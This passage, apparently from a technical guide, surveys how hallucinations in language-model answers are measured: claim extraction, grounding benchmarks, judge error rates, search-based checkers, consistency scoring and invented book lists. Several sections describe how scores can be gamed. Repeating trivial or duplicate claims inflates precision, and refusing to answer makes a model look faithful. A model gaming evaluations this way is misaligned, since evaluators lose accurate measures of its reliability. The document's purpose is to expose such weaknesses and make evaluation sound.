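### True separately, false together

An answer can be misleading even if each of its claims is true when checked separately. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had Llama-2-13b-chat write a biography of Dick Hanley from search results about two men with that name. The biography combined the 1936 birth date of a swimmer with the 1970 death date of an American football figure. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100 per cent, although no such person existed.

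Their remedy is to group claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then check each group against one person's page. When people applied this rule to biographies from two open models of the time, scores were 8 to 16 per cent lower than under FActScore. An answer may have combined facts about different people if its supporting evidence comes from several people's pages, or if its dates and careers don't fit into one life.

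The order of events can also mislead. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. In one example, a man was violent before his girlfriend left him and went out with someone else. Each event in the altered version is still true, but the new order makes the outing seem to have caused the violence.

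The researchers measured how often a judge scores a correct summary above an altered one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. FActScore reached 50.5 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, reading each summary whole, scored highest of the existing methods, at 64.2 per cent. Zheng and colleagues improved on other claim-based methods by also checking the order of events. An evaluator can test whether a method misses the order of events by rearranging them in a few correct answers. If the score stays the same, the claim list contains nothing about order or cause.

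### Lost qualifiers

If an answer says that Writer P allegedly copied a chapter of Novel L, and the extractor writes "Writer P copied a chapter of Novel L", the judge may mark the claim as unsupported even though newspapers reported the allegation. The model then loses credit for a careful and correct statement. The model can also gain credit for a false statement if the extractor drops "not" or "only in Portugal" and the shorter claim happens to be true.

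To find such losses, the evaluator can search answers for words like "allegedly", "may", "if", "not" and "according to", then check that the matching claims still contain them. Magomere and colleagues build a similar check into training. An automated judge marks each claim against a checklist that includes whether the claim has all the necessary qualifiers and whether it adds anything that isn't in the original sentence.

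### Duplicated and trivial claims

Repeating a safe claim is an easy way to raise precision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that says "Biden is a human" ten times could get a perfect score. Extractors also create duplicates from ordinary text. SAFE split one sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena into separate claims that Longwood House is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world.

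A claim is a duplicate if confirming another claim also confirms it. For example, confirming that the house is one of the best Napoleonic museums also confirms that it is a Napoleonic museum. CORE removes duplicates by selecting a set of claims in which none follows from any other. When Wanner and colleagues applied it to their biographies, the average list shrank from 43.5 claims to 24.0, but the score fell only from 33.0 to 32.3 per cent. When they restored context before splitting, the score fell further, from 44.6 to 40.9 per cent. Duplicates had a limited effect on these scores, probably because the extractor repeated false claims as well as true ones. Repetition would raise the score much more for a model that learned to repeat only its high-confidence claims.

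Trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number" from SAFE's lists, are true but tell the reader nothing. If an answer makes two real claims and one is false, its precision is 50 per cent, but adding "Writer P is a person" and "Novel L is a book" raises it to 75 per cent. Jiang and colleagues found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could easily exceed 80 per cent precision.

A trivial claim usually stays true when you replace its subject with another of the same kind. For example, "Writer P is a person" is true of any writer, but "Writer P won a national prize in 2010" is not. CORE uses a similar idea to weight claims. It estimates the probability that a claim is true given only background statements such as "this person exists", and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as the weight. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a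 probability of 0.05 gets about 3. CORE then subtracts a small amount from every weight and leaves out the trivial claims, whose weights become negative.

An unusually long list of claims is another warning sign. Magomere and colleagues ran two extraction prompts with the same small model on the same texts. FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims on average and led to final verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 64.3 per cent, while VeriScore's produced 8.3 claims and led to 69.6 per cent. In most of these tests a passage passed only if all its claims did, so every unnecessary claim gave the judge another chance to reject a correct passage. Trivial claims can therefore lower a score under this rule, though they would raise it under FActScore's scoring rule.

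## Checking an answer against a supplied document

Users often give a model a text and want an answer based only on it, such as a summary of a contract or a reply drawn from a company's help pages. The judge compares each claim in the answer with the document, without searching for other evidence, and decides whether the document entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

### Entailed, contradicted or left open

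A document entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever everything in the document is true, and contradicts the claim if it must then be false. If the claim could be either true or false, the document leaves it open. Logicians write D ⊨ c when document D entails claim c, and D ⊨ ¬c when it contradicts c.

Suppose a user supplies this invented passage and asks for a description of the hotel that uses nothing else:

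> Hotel M opened in Lisbon in 1921. It has 40 rooms and a library on the first floor. Guests may borrow three novels at a time.

| Claim in the answer | Relation to the passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel M has more than 30 rooms. | Entailed | Pass |
| Hotel M opened in 1931. | Contradicted | Fail |
| Hotel M has a restaurant. | Left open | Fail |
| An earthquake destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755. | Left open | Fail |

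The earthquake did happen, but nothing in the passage supports the claim, so it isn't grounded. A user who has only the passage can't tell this true addition from an invented one. A judge who accepted it would also need outside evidence for every other addition, which would turn the check into a test of factuality. *SCOPE* (2025) notes that keeping to the source matters most in fields that depend on conveying information accurately. A false claim passes if the document contains the same mistake, like the wrong date in the bookshop's stock list.

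### How FACTS Grounding works

Google's FACTS Grounding applies this test to long documents. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 prompts, half of them public. Each contains a document, a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents average 2,500 tokens (words or word fragments) and run up to 32,000, roughly 24,000 English words. In one prompt, the user asks how window-cleaning robots work and how they might affect people who now clean windows for a living. The researchers left out requests that need creative writing, expert knowledge or mathematics.

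Automated judges first check whether the answer addresses the request, using one broad question rather than a checklist of requirements. Without this eligibility check, a model could score well by saying very little. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that reply, but the user learns nothing from it.

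A model can avoid ungrounded claims even more easily by refusing to answer. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested models with prompts that warned them against making things up. With these prompts, ChatGPT-5-mini looked almost perfectly faithful in the same conditions where it failed to find the information, because it was refusing to answer.

The original eligibility check removed an answer only if all three judges found it inadequate, so mildly evasive answers could still pass. The check lowered scores by 1 to 5 per cent and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

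In the grounding check, judges compare every claim with the document. One ungrounded claim fails the whole answer, though greetings and opinions need no support. The prompt has a large effect on the results. On about 400 answers that people had labelled, GPT-4o passed 94 per cent of the ungrounded ones when it gave a single verdict on each answer, but only 32 per cent when it had to label each sentence and quote the document. The more detailed prompt also made it reject 17 per cent of the grounded answers, up from 1 per cent.

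Each judge's score is the percentage of answers it passes, with ineligible answers counted as failures. The final score is the average across judges. Models tend to favour their own answers, so the original judges came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In this test, the judges rated their own answers 3.2 per cent higher on average.

### Newer scores, and the judges behind them

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It also tested how well models answer questions using a search engine.

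| Model | Grounding | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% |

The model that found the most answers by searching was not the best at grounding, or keeping to a supplied document, and o3 was good at searching but very poor at grounding. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.2 per cent, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter.

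Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. GPT-4o scored 78.8 per cent under the original judges, while the newer GPT-4.1 scored 45.6 per cent on the same prompts under the new judges, which are probably much stricter.

They also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human labels on 320 answers, and their published figures imply these error rates:

| Judge | Grounded answers it rejected | Ungrounded answers it passed |
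|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 32% |

People found 79 per cent of these answers grounded, but the two judges' average would have been 70 per cent. One model's lead of a few points on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that it is better grounded, even when the lead exceeds the published margin of error of about two points. That margin reflects the number of prompts and leaves out the judges' mistakes.

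### TRIVIA+: longer documents and flawed labels

Many tests of grounding judges use short documents. The longest document in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, an earlier test, has 2,800 characters. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, which has documents of up to 94,000 characters, with a median of 2,800. It contains 3,224 answers from three models. The researchers chose questions on which a model's answer shared few words with the reference, and 35 per cent of the answers were ungrounded.

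Trained annotators labelled every sentence, and an answer failed if any sentence in it was bad. For example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg had the right dates and place but failed because it added a casualty figure that was not in the document. For a third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, and up to four more joined if they disagreed. For the rest, the researchers dropped the least reliable annotators and used three people per answer. Agreement was still modest (Fleiss' kappa of 0.46). Even after training, individual annotators were right only about 77 per cent of the time, which shows how hard it is to check long documents by hand.

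Chen and colleagues compared a plain model judge with more specialised detectors. The table gives their F1 scores for finding ungrounded answers.

| Detector | All documents | Under 1,000 characters | Over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a plain prompt | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.621 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which tests whether repeated answers agree | 0.675 | 0.739 | 0.508 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on labelled answers | 0.663 | 0.725 | 0.504 |

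The plain judge did best overall, even though the researchers used the test data to choose the most favourable pass marks for the other two detectors. On RAGTruth, however, the trained model scored 0.671 and the plain judge 0.617.

All three scored lower on long documents. This may be partly because only 28 per cent of the answers about long documents were ungrounded, compared with 40 per cent for short ones, and F1 tends to fall when ungrounded answers are rarer. But the plain judge's score fell much less on the same mix of answers.

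TRIVIA+ also includes four sets of deliberately flawed labels, because evaluators often have to train detectors on imperfect labels. A model judge produced one set. Two others substitute labels from annotators who disagreed with the final verdict, and the last flips labels at random. Training on flawed labels lowered Mistral's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643.

Flawed labels did more harm when the researchers used them to test a detector. They prompted Claude with three worked examples and scored its verdicts against labels that a model had produced with nearly the same prompt. Claude's F1 was 0.929 against those labels but only 0.692 against human labels. Validating a judge against labels from a similar judge mostly measures how similar the two are.

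### Small classifiers and large judges

A grounding classifier is a small model trained only to decide whether a document supports a claim. MiniCheck 7B, for example, was trained on about 35,000 examples. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) compared MiniCheck 7B with general models on claims from 14 existing datasets, after correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous cases. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

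| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.0 |
| o1 | 85.4 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size | 67.2 |

Special training thus closed most of the gap between a small model and the largest ones. MiniCheck was weakest on claims that require several steps of reasoning, such as "Hotel M is older than the museum next door" when the two opening dates are pages apart. Seo and colleagues improved a small model's results on such claims by training it on artificial examples of multi-step reasoning. MiniCheck ranked second, ahead of o1, on the uncorrected labels, so errors in a test set can reverse a comparison of judges.

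Even smaller classifiers can handle simpler tasks. In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (2025), a version of RoBERTa with 355 million parameters reached 90.2 per cent accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, close to the best large models that had no special training. The task was to decide whether a short passage contains the answer to a question, which is easier than checking every claim in a long reply. The classifier did worse than the large models on Touché, a harder dataset.

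The main advantage of small classifiers is that they are cheaper to run. Seo and colleagues consider large judges impractical for training a model to be more factual, because that requires scoring a huge number of answers. Small classifiers suit such volumes if the documents are short. Jacovi and colleagues chose large judges for FACTS Grounding partly because specialised classifiers accept only short texts or can't do the necessary reasoning.

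Some specialised methods also need a lot of memory. When Chen and colleagues tested one that uses a Llama 2 model's internal signals, 14 to 22 per cent of the answers were too long to process on a graphics card with 95 gigabytes of memory. An evaluator can let a classifier approve the claims that closely paraphrase the document, then send the rest to a large model or a person.

### Where raters disagree

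Raters can agree on what a document contains and still disagree about whether it supports a claim.

| Borderline case | Document | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable inference | A company will "pick, pack, ship" products. | The company handles fulfilment logistics. |
| Common knowledge | The golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. | Nicklaus won the Masters six times. |
| Rounding | The total was 1,000.3. | The total was 1,000. |
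| Overstatement | Several guests praised the library. | Guests love the library. |

The TRIVIA+ guidelines allow paraphrases, arithmetic and conclusions that follow from the document, so the claim about logistics passes. Annotators may look up general terms but not facts about particular people, events or dates. For example, an article that gives only the name "Docter" doesn't support an answer that calls him Pixar's chief creative officer. One of the FACTS Grounding prompts is stricter and allows outside knowledge only if it is "truly trivial".

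The claim about Nicklaus is harder to judge, because golf fans know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket and may not notice that they are using outside knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labels such sentences "Out-Dependent", meaning that the document supports them only in combination with outside knowledge. Annotators must cite a reliable source for that knowledge. About 9 per cent of the 2,044 summary sentences in the paper's collection received this label, so a test's scores could easily shift by several points if each rater decides how to treat such sentences.

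Whether rounding is acceptable depends on the purpose. A tourist won't mind if a total is off by 0.3, but an accountant might. Overstatement is more a matter of degree, and it was the main reason GPT-5.2 flagged far more claims about YouTube videos than two other judges did.

These cases are common in published tests. Seo and colleagues found that 9 per cent of their 1,749 examples were ambiguous and that another 7 per cent had the wrong label. Outside knowledge caused 20 per cent of the ambiguous cases, and numerical precision caused 10 per cent. Most of the others came from unclear wording or from documents that left out context, such as a person's full name.

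### Obedience or invention?

Fan and colleagues object that grounding tests may not cleanly measure a model's tendency to hallucinate, because the results also depend on how well it follows an instruction to use only the supplied text. A model that adds the Lisbon earthquake to its description of Hotel M breaks that instruction without inventing anything. FACTS Grounding would fail that answer just as it would fail one with an invented restaurant. o3's score of 36 per cent therefore doesn't show whether the model made things up or added true background.

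It is hard to isolate obedience by changing the instruction. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on 959 questions, with contexts that were sometimes misleading, and then repeated the test with an instruction to stay faithful to the context. The instruction changed how much the models used the context, how much they relied on outside knowledge and how often they declined to answer. Because all three changed together, the difference between the two runs does not measure obedience alone.

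One reply is that these users want the model to stick to the document. A lawyer who asks what a contract contains has no use for a clause that is common in other contracts, even if the model remembers it correctly. Jacovi and colleagues apply this principle in their test, which requires models to set aside outside knowledge even when it conflicts with the document. This reasoning justifies the test as a measure of usefulness, but a low score still does not prove that a model made something up.

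More detailed labels address the objection better. Ding and colleagues call a sentence "Fabricated" only if neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it, and they label contradictions separately. By their count, about 6 per cent of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were fabricated or contradicted the document, a figure that excludes true additions. The extra label takes more work, because someone has to search for outside evidence whenever the document leaves a claim open. But it lets an evaluator report how often a model fabricates claims separately from how often it ignores the instruction.

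## Checking claims against outside sources

When a prompt comes without a document, the judge needs outside evidence. An evaluator can give it a fixed collection, as Min and colleagues did when they checked biographies against Wikipedia, or let it search the web. The web covers far more subjects than a fixed collection, but a verdict based on a search depends on which pages the judge finds, how much of them it reads and when it stops looking.

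### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose an answer contains the claim "Writer P won the National Prize for Novel L in 2010", when in fact the novel only reached the shortlist. A careful judge might work like this:

1. It writes a query, such as "Writer P Novel L National Prize 2010".
2. It runs the search and receives a list of links. Each has a title and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page.
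3. It chooses sources. A bookshop listing probably repeats the publisher's text, so the judge opens a newspaper article instead.
4. It reads the article. The snippet contained the writer, the novel, the prize and the year, but the full text shows that Novel L was one of six books on the shortlist.
5. It tries to decide. The article came out before the award, so it doesn't settle who won.
6. It searches again, this time for "National Prize 2010 winner". The organisers' website lists a different novel, so the judge marks the claim as contradicted and stops.

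A judge that read only the first snippet could easily have accepted the claim. The second query also worked better because it left out Writer P. A query that repeats the claim tends to return pages that make the same claim, while a neutral query can bring up the correct answer.

### SAFE and the trouble with snippets

Many later methods build on SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues released in 2024 along with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. For each claim, SAFE writes a search query and uses the results to write the next one. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. According to Bang and colleagues, the original version used GPT-3.5 Turbo as its language model and searched Google through a service called Serper.

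Fan and colleagues consider this good enough for easy facts that appear in encyclopedias. But Serper returns snippets, not full pages. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that snippets averaged 24 words and full pages about 7,000. The evidence needed to judge a claim may be in a table or footnote that the snippet leaves out, so SAFE may reject a true claim. It may also accept a false one because the snippet is ambiguous, as in the prize example.

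LongFact has also become too easy for the best models. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of about 1 per cent on it, even without web access. They attribute the low rate to LongFact's topics, most of which are well documented online.

### HalluHard: cited answers and full sources

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard, released in February 2026, to be harder for models and to give the judge better evidence. It has 950 starting questions in four fields.

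| Field | Questions | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 250 | An existing collection, plus 50 that a language model wrote from past Californian bar exams |
| Research | 250 | Abstracts of papers from 2023 or earlier, half with over 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30 |
| Medical guidelines | 250 | Guidelines available before 2023, such as those from Britain's NICE |
| Coding | 200 | Programming tasks in Python, Scala, R and Elixir |

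In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness would testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic talked about visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether the court can admit this testimony.

Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the starting question and then two natural follow-up questions, each written by a second language model that has read the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims, so that the judge can check those sources.

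For the legal, research and medical questions, the judge extracts claims that come with a reference. It searches up to five times per claim but stops as soon as it has enough evidence. Each search returns five results, and the judge typically opens at most two web pages and one PDF. A program selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and GPT-5-mini uses them to give a verdict on the claim. If it can't reach a verdict, the claim goes to a model that runs its own web search.

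For each claim, the judge gives separate verdicts on whether the answer correctly cites a real source and whether that source supports the claim. In one example, an answer cites a real paper for the statement that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but the paper requires SimpleQA questions to have answers that do not change over time. The claim therefore fails the second check, an error the judge would have missed if it had only looked up the title.

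A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check, so the published rate is not the share of false claims. A true statement that cites the wrong paper fails, and a claim that cites a real source may fail if the judge can't find that source online. A false statement without a citation, however, may never reach the judge.

For code, the judge instead reads the whole answer and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls anything that does not exist. If the judge searched for each function separately, a function that the model defined earlier in its answer would look invented.

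### How well the judge agrees with people

To test the judge, two postgraduate students extracted and labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took about ten hours, because they had to understand the cited papers first. The table compares their labels with those of three automated judges.

| Agreement | Source exists | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
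| HalluHard's judge with the people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three judges did well at checking whether a source exists. Checking what the source supports was harder, and HalluHard's judge came closest to human judgments on this. It took about as long as the OpenAI model and cost about a third as much.

The judge reads full papers, so its lead over SAFE is expected, but that lead is only about seven claims in 120. All ten answers were about research, where important details are often deep inside a PDF, so the lead might be smaller in other fields. The percentages also don't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. If most of its disagreements with people were false alarms, the true hallucination rates for research questions would be several points lower than the published ones.

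### What HalluHard found

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 starting questions from each of the three citation-based fields and judged up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 coding questions. The table shows hallucination rates for some of the 17 configurations they tested.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
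| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

The averages are hard to interpret because they mix two units. The first three columns give the share of claims that failed, while the coding column gives the share of answers with at least one fault such as an invented package or function.

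Web search helped most with research and medical questions. It made little difference to GPT-5.2's legal answers or Claude's code, where error rates rose slightly. On research questions, search cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent. Even with search, the cited sources did not support 29.5 per cent of Claude's claims and 51.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they often cited papers they had not read in full. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which may explain its lower rate of unsupported claims.

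Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Error rates generally rose with each turn for the citation-based questions but fell for code, probably because the follow-up questions about code were narrower. A test with only one question per conversation would not detect the repeated errors or the changes in error rates.

In May 2026, the project's website, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, still gave a hallucination rate of about 30 per cent for the strongest configurations, naming both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with web search. GPT-5.2's average in the paper is higher, at 38.2 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these figures describe the field around the end of 2025.

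### Searching only when in doubt

Searching for every claim soon becomes expensive. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAFE made an average of 107 searches per answer. Many were redundant, because claims about the same person or event lead to the same pages. In the older methods the paper examined, about a quarter to two thirds of the links were repeats.

FaStfact reduces the number of searches by having the model that extracts the claims also judge them from memory. The model labels each claim as supported, not supported, irrelevant, likely supported, likely not supported or unsure. FaStfact skips the search only if the label is one of the first three and the model assigned it a probability above a set threshold. For the remaining claims, FaStfact downloads full web pages, picks out the most relevant passages and asks the model again.

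Wan and colleagues compared FaStfact with other methods on 400 answers that people had checked. FaStfact used about 5,600 tokens per answer, while SAFE used nearly 50,000. The answers' overall score combines their accuracy with the number of supported claims. FaStfact scored them at 0.780, close to the 0.792 calculated from people's labels. SAFE scored them at 0.960, partly because it extracts many redundant claims.

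FaStfact's scores closely matched those from people's labels on average because its errors on different types of answer cancelled out. It scored biographies at 0.677 when people's labels gave 0.522, and answers from HelloBench, a set of open-ended questions and essay tasks, at 0.774 when people's labels gave 0.889. Using FaStfact only for biographies would have made the models look much more accurate than they were.

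EAVer goes further by grouping related claims. If an answer makes five claims about Writer P, the model rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low. If all five ratings are high, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the group, writes a short summary and uses it to judge all five claims. Zheng and colleagues trained small models to do this, using 1,447 worked examples from Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows results for their best version, which has 8 billion parameters, on the answers that Wan and colleagues collected. The number of searches is an average over two test sets.

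| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAVer | 3 | 74 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 from memory | 0 | 72 | 42% |
| FIRE, which searches until it can decide | 38 | 69 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore, a faster successor to VeriScore | 16 | 65 | 36% |
| SAFE | 107 | 62 | 66% |

EAVer performed best and used about a fifth as many searches as the method with the next fewest, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8's strong result shows how much a large model can judge from memory, but the model was less reliable on the second test set, where it accepted 69 per cent of unsupported claims. Smaller models did worse. Before training, the model behind EAVer accepted about 89 per cent of unsupported claims on both sets.

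These figures suggest that the main risk of skipping searches is shared error. Language models learn from much of the same text, so the model that checks an answer may have learned the same mistake as the model that wrote it. Suppose many websites wrongly date Novel L to 2009. The first model writes "2009", and the second is so confident in that date that it skips the search that might have found the correct one. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help much, because models are most confident in the errors that are widespread in their training data.

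When a checker accepts some claims without searching for evidence, an evaluator can estimate how many unsupported claims it misses by searching for evidence on a random sample of them. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 claims this way. If a thorough search on 100 of the 600 finds four unsupported claims, the checker has probably missed about 24 in total. The evaluator can then decide whether avoiding those searches is worth the missed errors. Separate samples for each subject work best, since a checker may be reliable on chemistry but not on Portuguese novels.

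### When the evidence doesn't settle the claim

Even a thorough search can leave a claim undecided. FaStfact labels such claims either "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence", while VeriScore labels both kinds "inconclusive". FaStfact's score counts both as unsupported, but they call for different responses. More searching may resolve a lack of evidence, while a conflict requires someone to decide which source to trust.

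When sources disagree, the judge should first look for an explanation. If the publisher's website dates Novel L to 2008 and a library catalogue dates it to 2009, the book may have come out in hardback one year and in paperback the next, in which case both dates are defensible. If the conflict is real, the evaluator needs a ranking of sources, and should set it before seeing any answers to avoid favouring whichever source agrees with the model. Claims that remain in dispute should go in a separate category.

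A source may be out of date. For example, a 2015 profile may describe Novel L as Writer P's latest book even though she has published two more since. The judge should compare the date of the page with the date of the answer. If an evaluator checks an old answer against a new page, the answer may look wrong even though it was correct at the time. HalluHard's medical questions are open to this problem because they come from guidelines available before 2023, which may have been revised. Saving a copy of each page, with the date of the search, lets others see what the judge relied on.

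Five websites that give the same wrong publication date for a novel may all have copied it from one catalogue entry. A judge that counts pages will treat their agreement as strong evidence. Identical wording or the same unusual spelling suggests a common origin, and the judge should then count the pages as one source. A scan of the novel's copyright page is better evidence than any number of listings.

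Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when information is scarce or behind a paywall. To estimate how often true claims go unsupported for this reason, an evaluator can draw 100 true claims from printed copies of obscure novels and run them through the same search. If the judge finds support for only 60, many of its "unsupported" verdicts on similar claims reflect missing evidence rather than errors by the model.

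### Checks that use no source

Some methods don't search outside sources and instead look for signs that a model is guessing. Most of them have the model answer the same prompt several times. The model will usually repeat a fact it has learned well, while details it guesses tend to change between answers.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several families of these methods. The simplest splits the original answer into claims and checks each one against the repeated answers. With m repeated answers, the score of claim c is

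score(c) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

where p₁ is the probability that the first repeated answer entails the claim, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on. A small language model trained to recognise entailment estimates these probabilities. If nine of ten repeated biographies of Writer P clearly give 2008 as the year of Novel L, and the tenth gives 2011, the claim "Novel L came out in 2008" scores about 0.9. If the original answer also puts her birth in Coimbra, but only two of the ten do, that claim scores about 0.2.

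Other methods are more elaborate:

- Graph methods collect the claims from all the answers and link each claim to every answer that entails it. Claims with a central place in this network get high scores.
- Question methods turn a claim into a question, have the model answer it several times and measure how well the replies agree.
- Matching methods compare each sentence with the most similar sentence in every other answer.
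- A model can also state how confident it is in each claim, which requires no repeated answers.

The researchers tested these methods on answers from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The prompts asked for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, they generated one original answer and ten more to compare it with. They measured each method's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

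The best method for each combination of model and dataset scored between 0.67 and 0.80, with higher scores for biographies. The simple entailment method scored highest in three of the ten combinations. Graph methods beat it in the other seven by at most 0.01, but they require much more computation. Scoring whole sentences worked less well, with a maximum of 0.72.

Methods that check claims by asking questions did poorly, scoring 0.56 to 0.65. The researchers explain this with the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers because she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the model may give a different one each time without making a mistake. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer.

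At these levels of accuracy, the scores are useful for choosing which claims to check but not for deciding whether a claim is true. They are also poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 does not mean the claim has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. In one experiment, removing the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72 to about 90 per cent. This improvement required discarding half the content, and about one in ten of the remaining claims was still wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash also labelled the claims as correct or incorrect by comparing them with Wikipedia, so some apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

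A true claim can also score low because it is a minor detail. For example, the name of Writer P's first school may appear in only one of ten biographies because it isn't important enough to include in the others. Bouchard and colleagues tried a version of the entailment score that ignores such omissions, but it did worse in all ten combinations. Perhaps models tend to omit the details they are most uncertain about. Omissions would then be a useful warning on average, even though they unfairly lower the scores of some true claims.

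Errors that a model repeats every time are a bigger problem. If it has wrongly learned that Novel L came out in 2009, all ten biographies will give that year, and the claim will score close to 1. More repetitions won't expose the error, and Bouchard and colleagues found little benefit beyond five. Asking a different model may help, unless it learned the same wrong date. An evaluator who uses these scores to decide which claims to look up should therefore include some of the highest-scoring ones, because the consistent errors will be among them.

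## Finding invented items in recommendations

A judge can look up each recommended item in a catalogue, but a missing entry doesn't prove that the item is invented. The catalogue may be incomplete or list the item under another name.

### Why these requests invite invention

In May 2025 the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Only five exist, according to KPBS's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). A freelance writer had produced the list partly with AI and, as Fortune (2025) reports, had not double-checked it.

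Gizmodo's *Chicago Paper Publishes ‘Summer Reading List’ of Fake Books Created With AI* (2025) marks the first ten titles on the list as fake and the last five as real. All 15 authors are real, so a judge who checked only the authors' names would have passed the whole list. The descriptions made the fake books more convincing by referring to each author's career.

| Author | Invented title | What the description added |
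|---|---|---|
| Isabel Allende | Tidewater Dreams | It is her first "climate fiction novel" |
| Andy Weir | The Last Algorithm | It follows *The Martian* and *Project Hail Mary*, which he did write |
| Rumaan Alam | The Longest Day | It follows *Leave the World Behind*, which he did write |

Some claims in these descriptions are true, so a judge that splits the text into claims could give partial credit for recommending a book that doesn't exist.

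One list can't show how often models invent books, but it illustrates why such requests are risky. They usually specify a number of items, so a model that can recall only five suitable books must either return a short list or make up the rest. The required format can also encourage invention. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) required GPT-4.1 to recommend five papers on each topic without any explanation. The prompt allowed the model to leave a field such as the page numbers blank, but didn't let it explain why a list was short.

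A model can also easily make up a name from real parts. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a method of analysing customers, it offered "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The paper is invented, but the journal exists, two of the surnames belong to researchers who wrote a marketing paper together, and the title begins like that of a real article.

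A model is more likely to invent items when the subject is little known, because it has seen fewer real ones. Tests on papers, films and toys support this.

### Four checks for each item

For each item, the judge should answer four questions in order:

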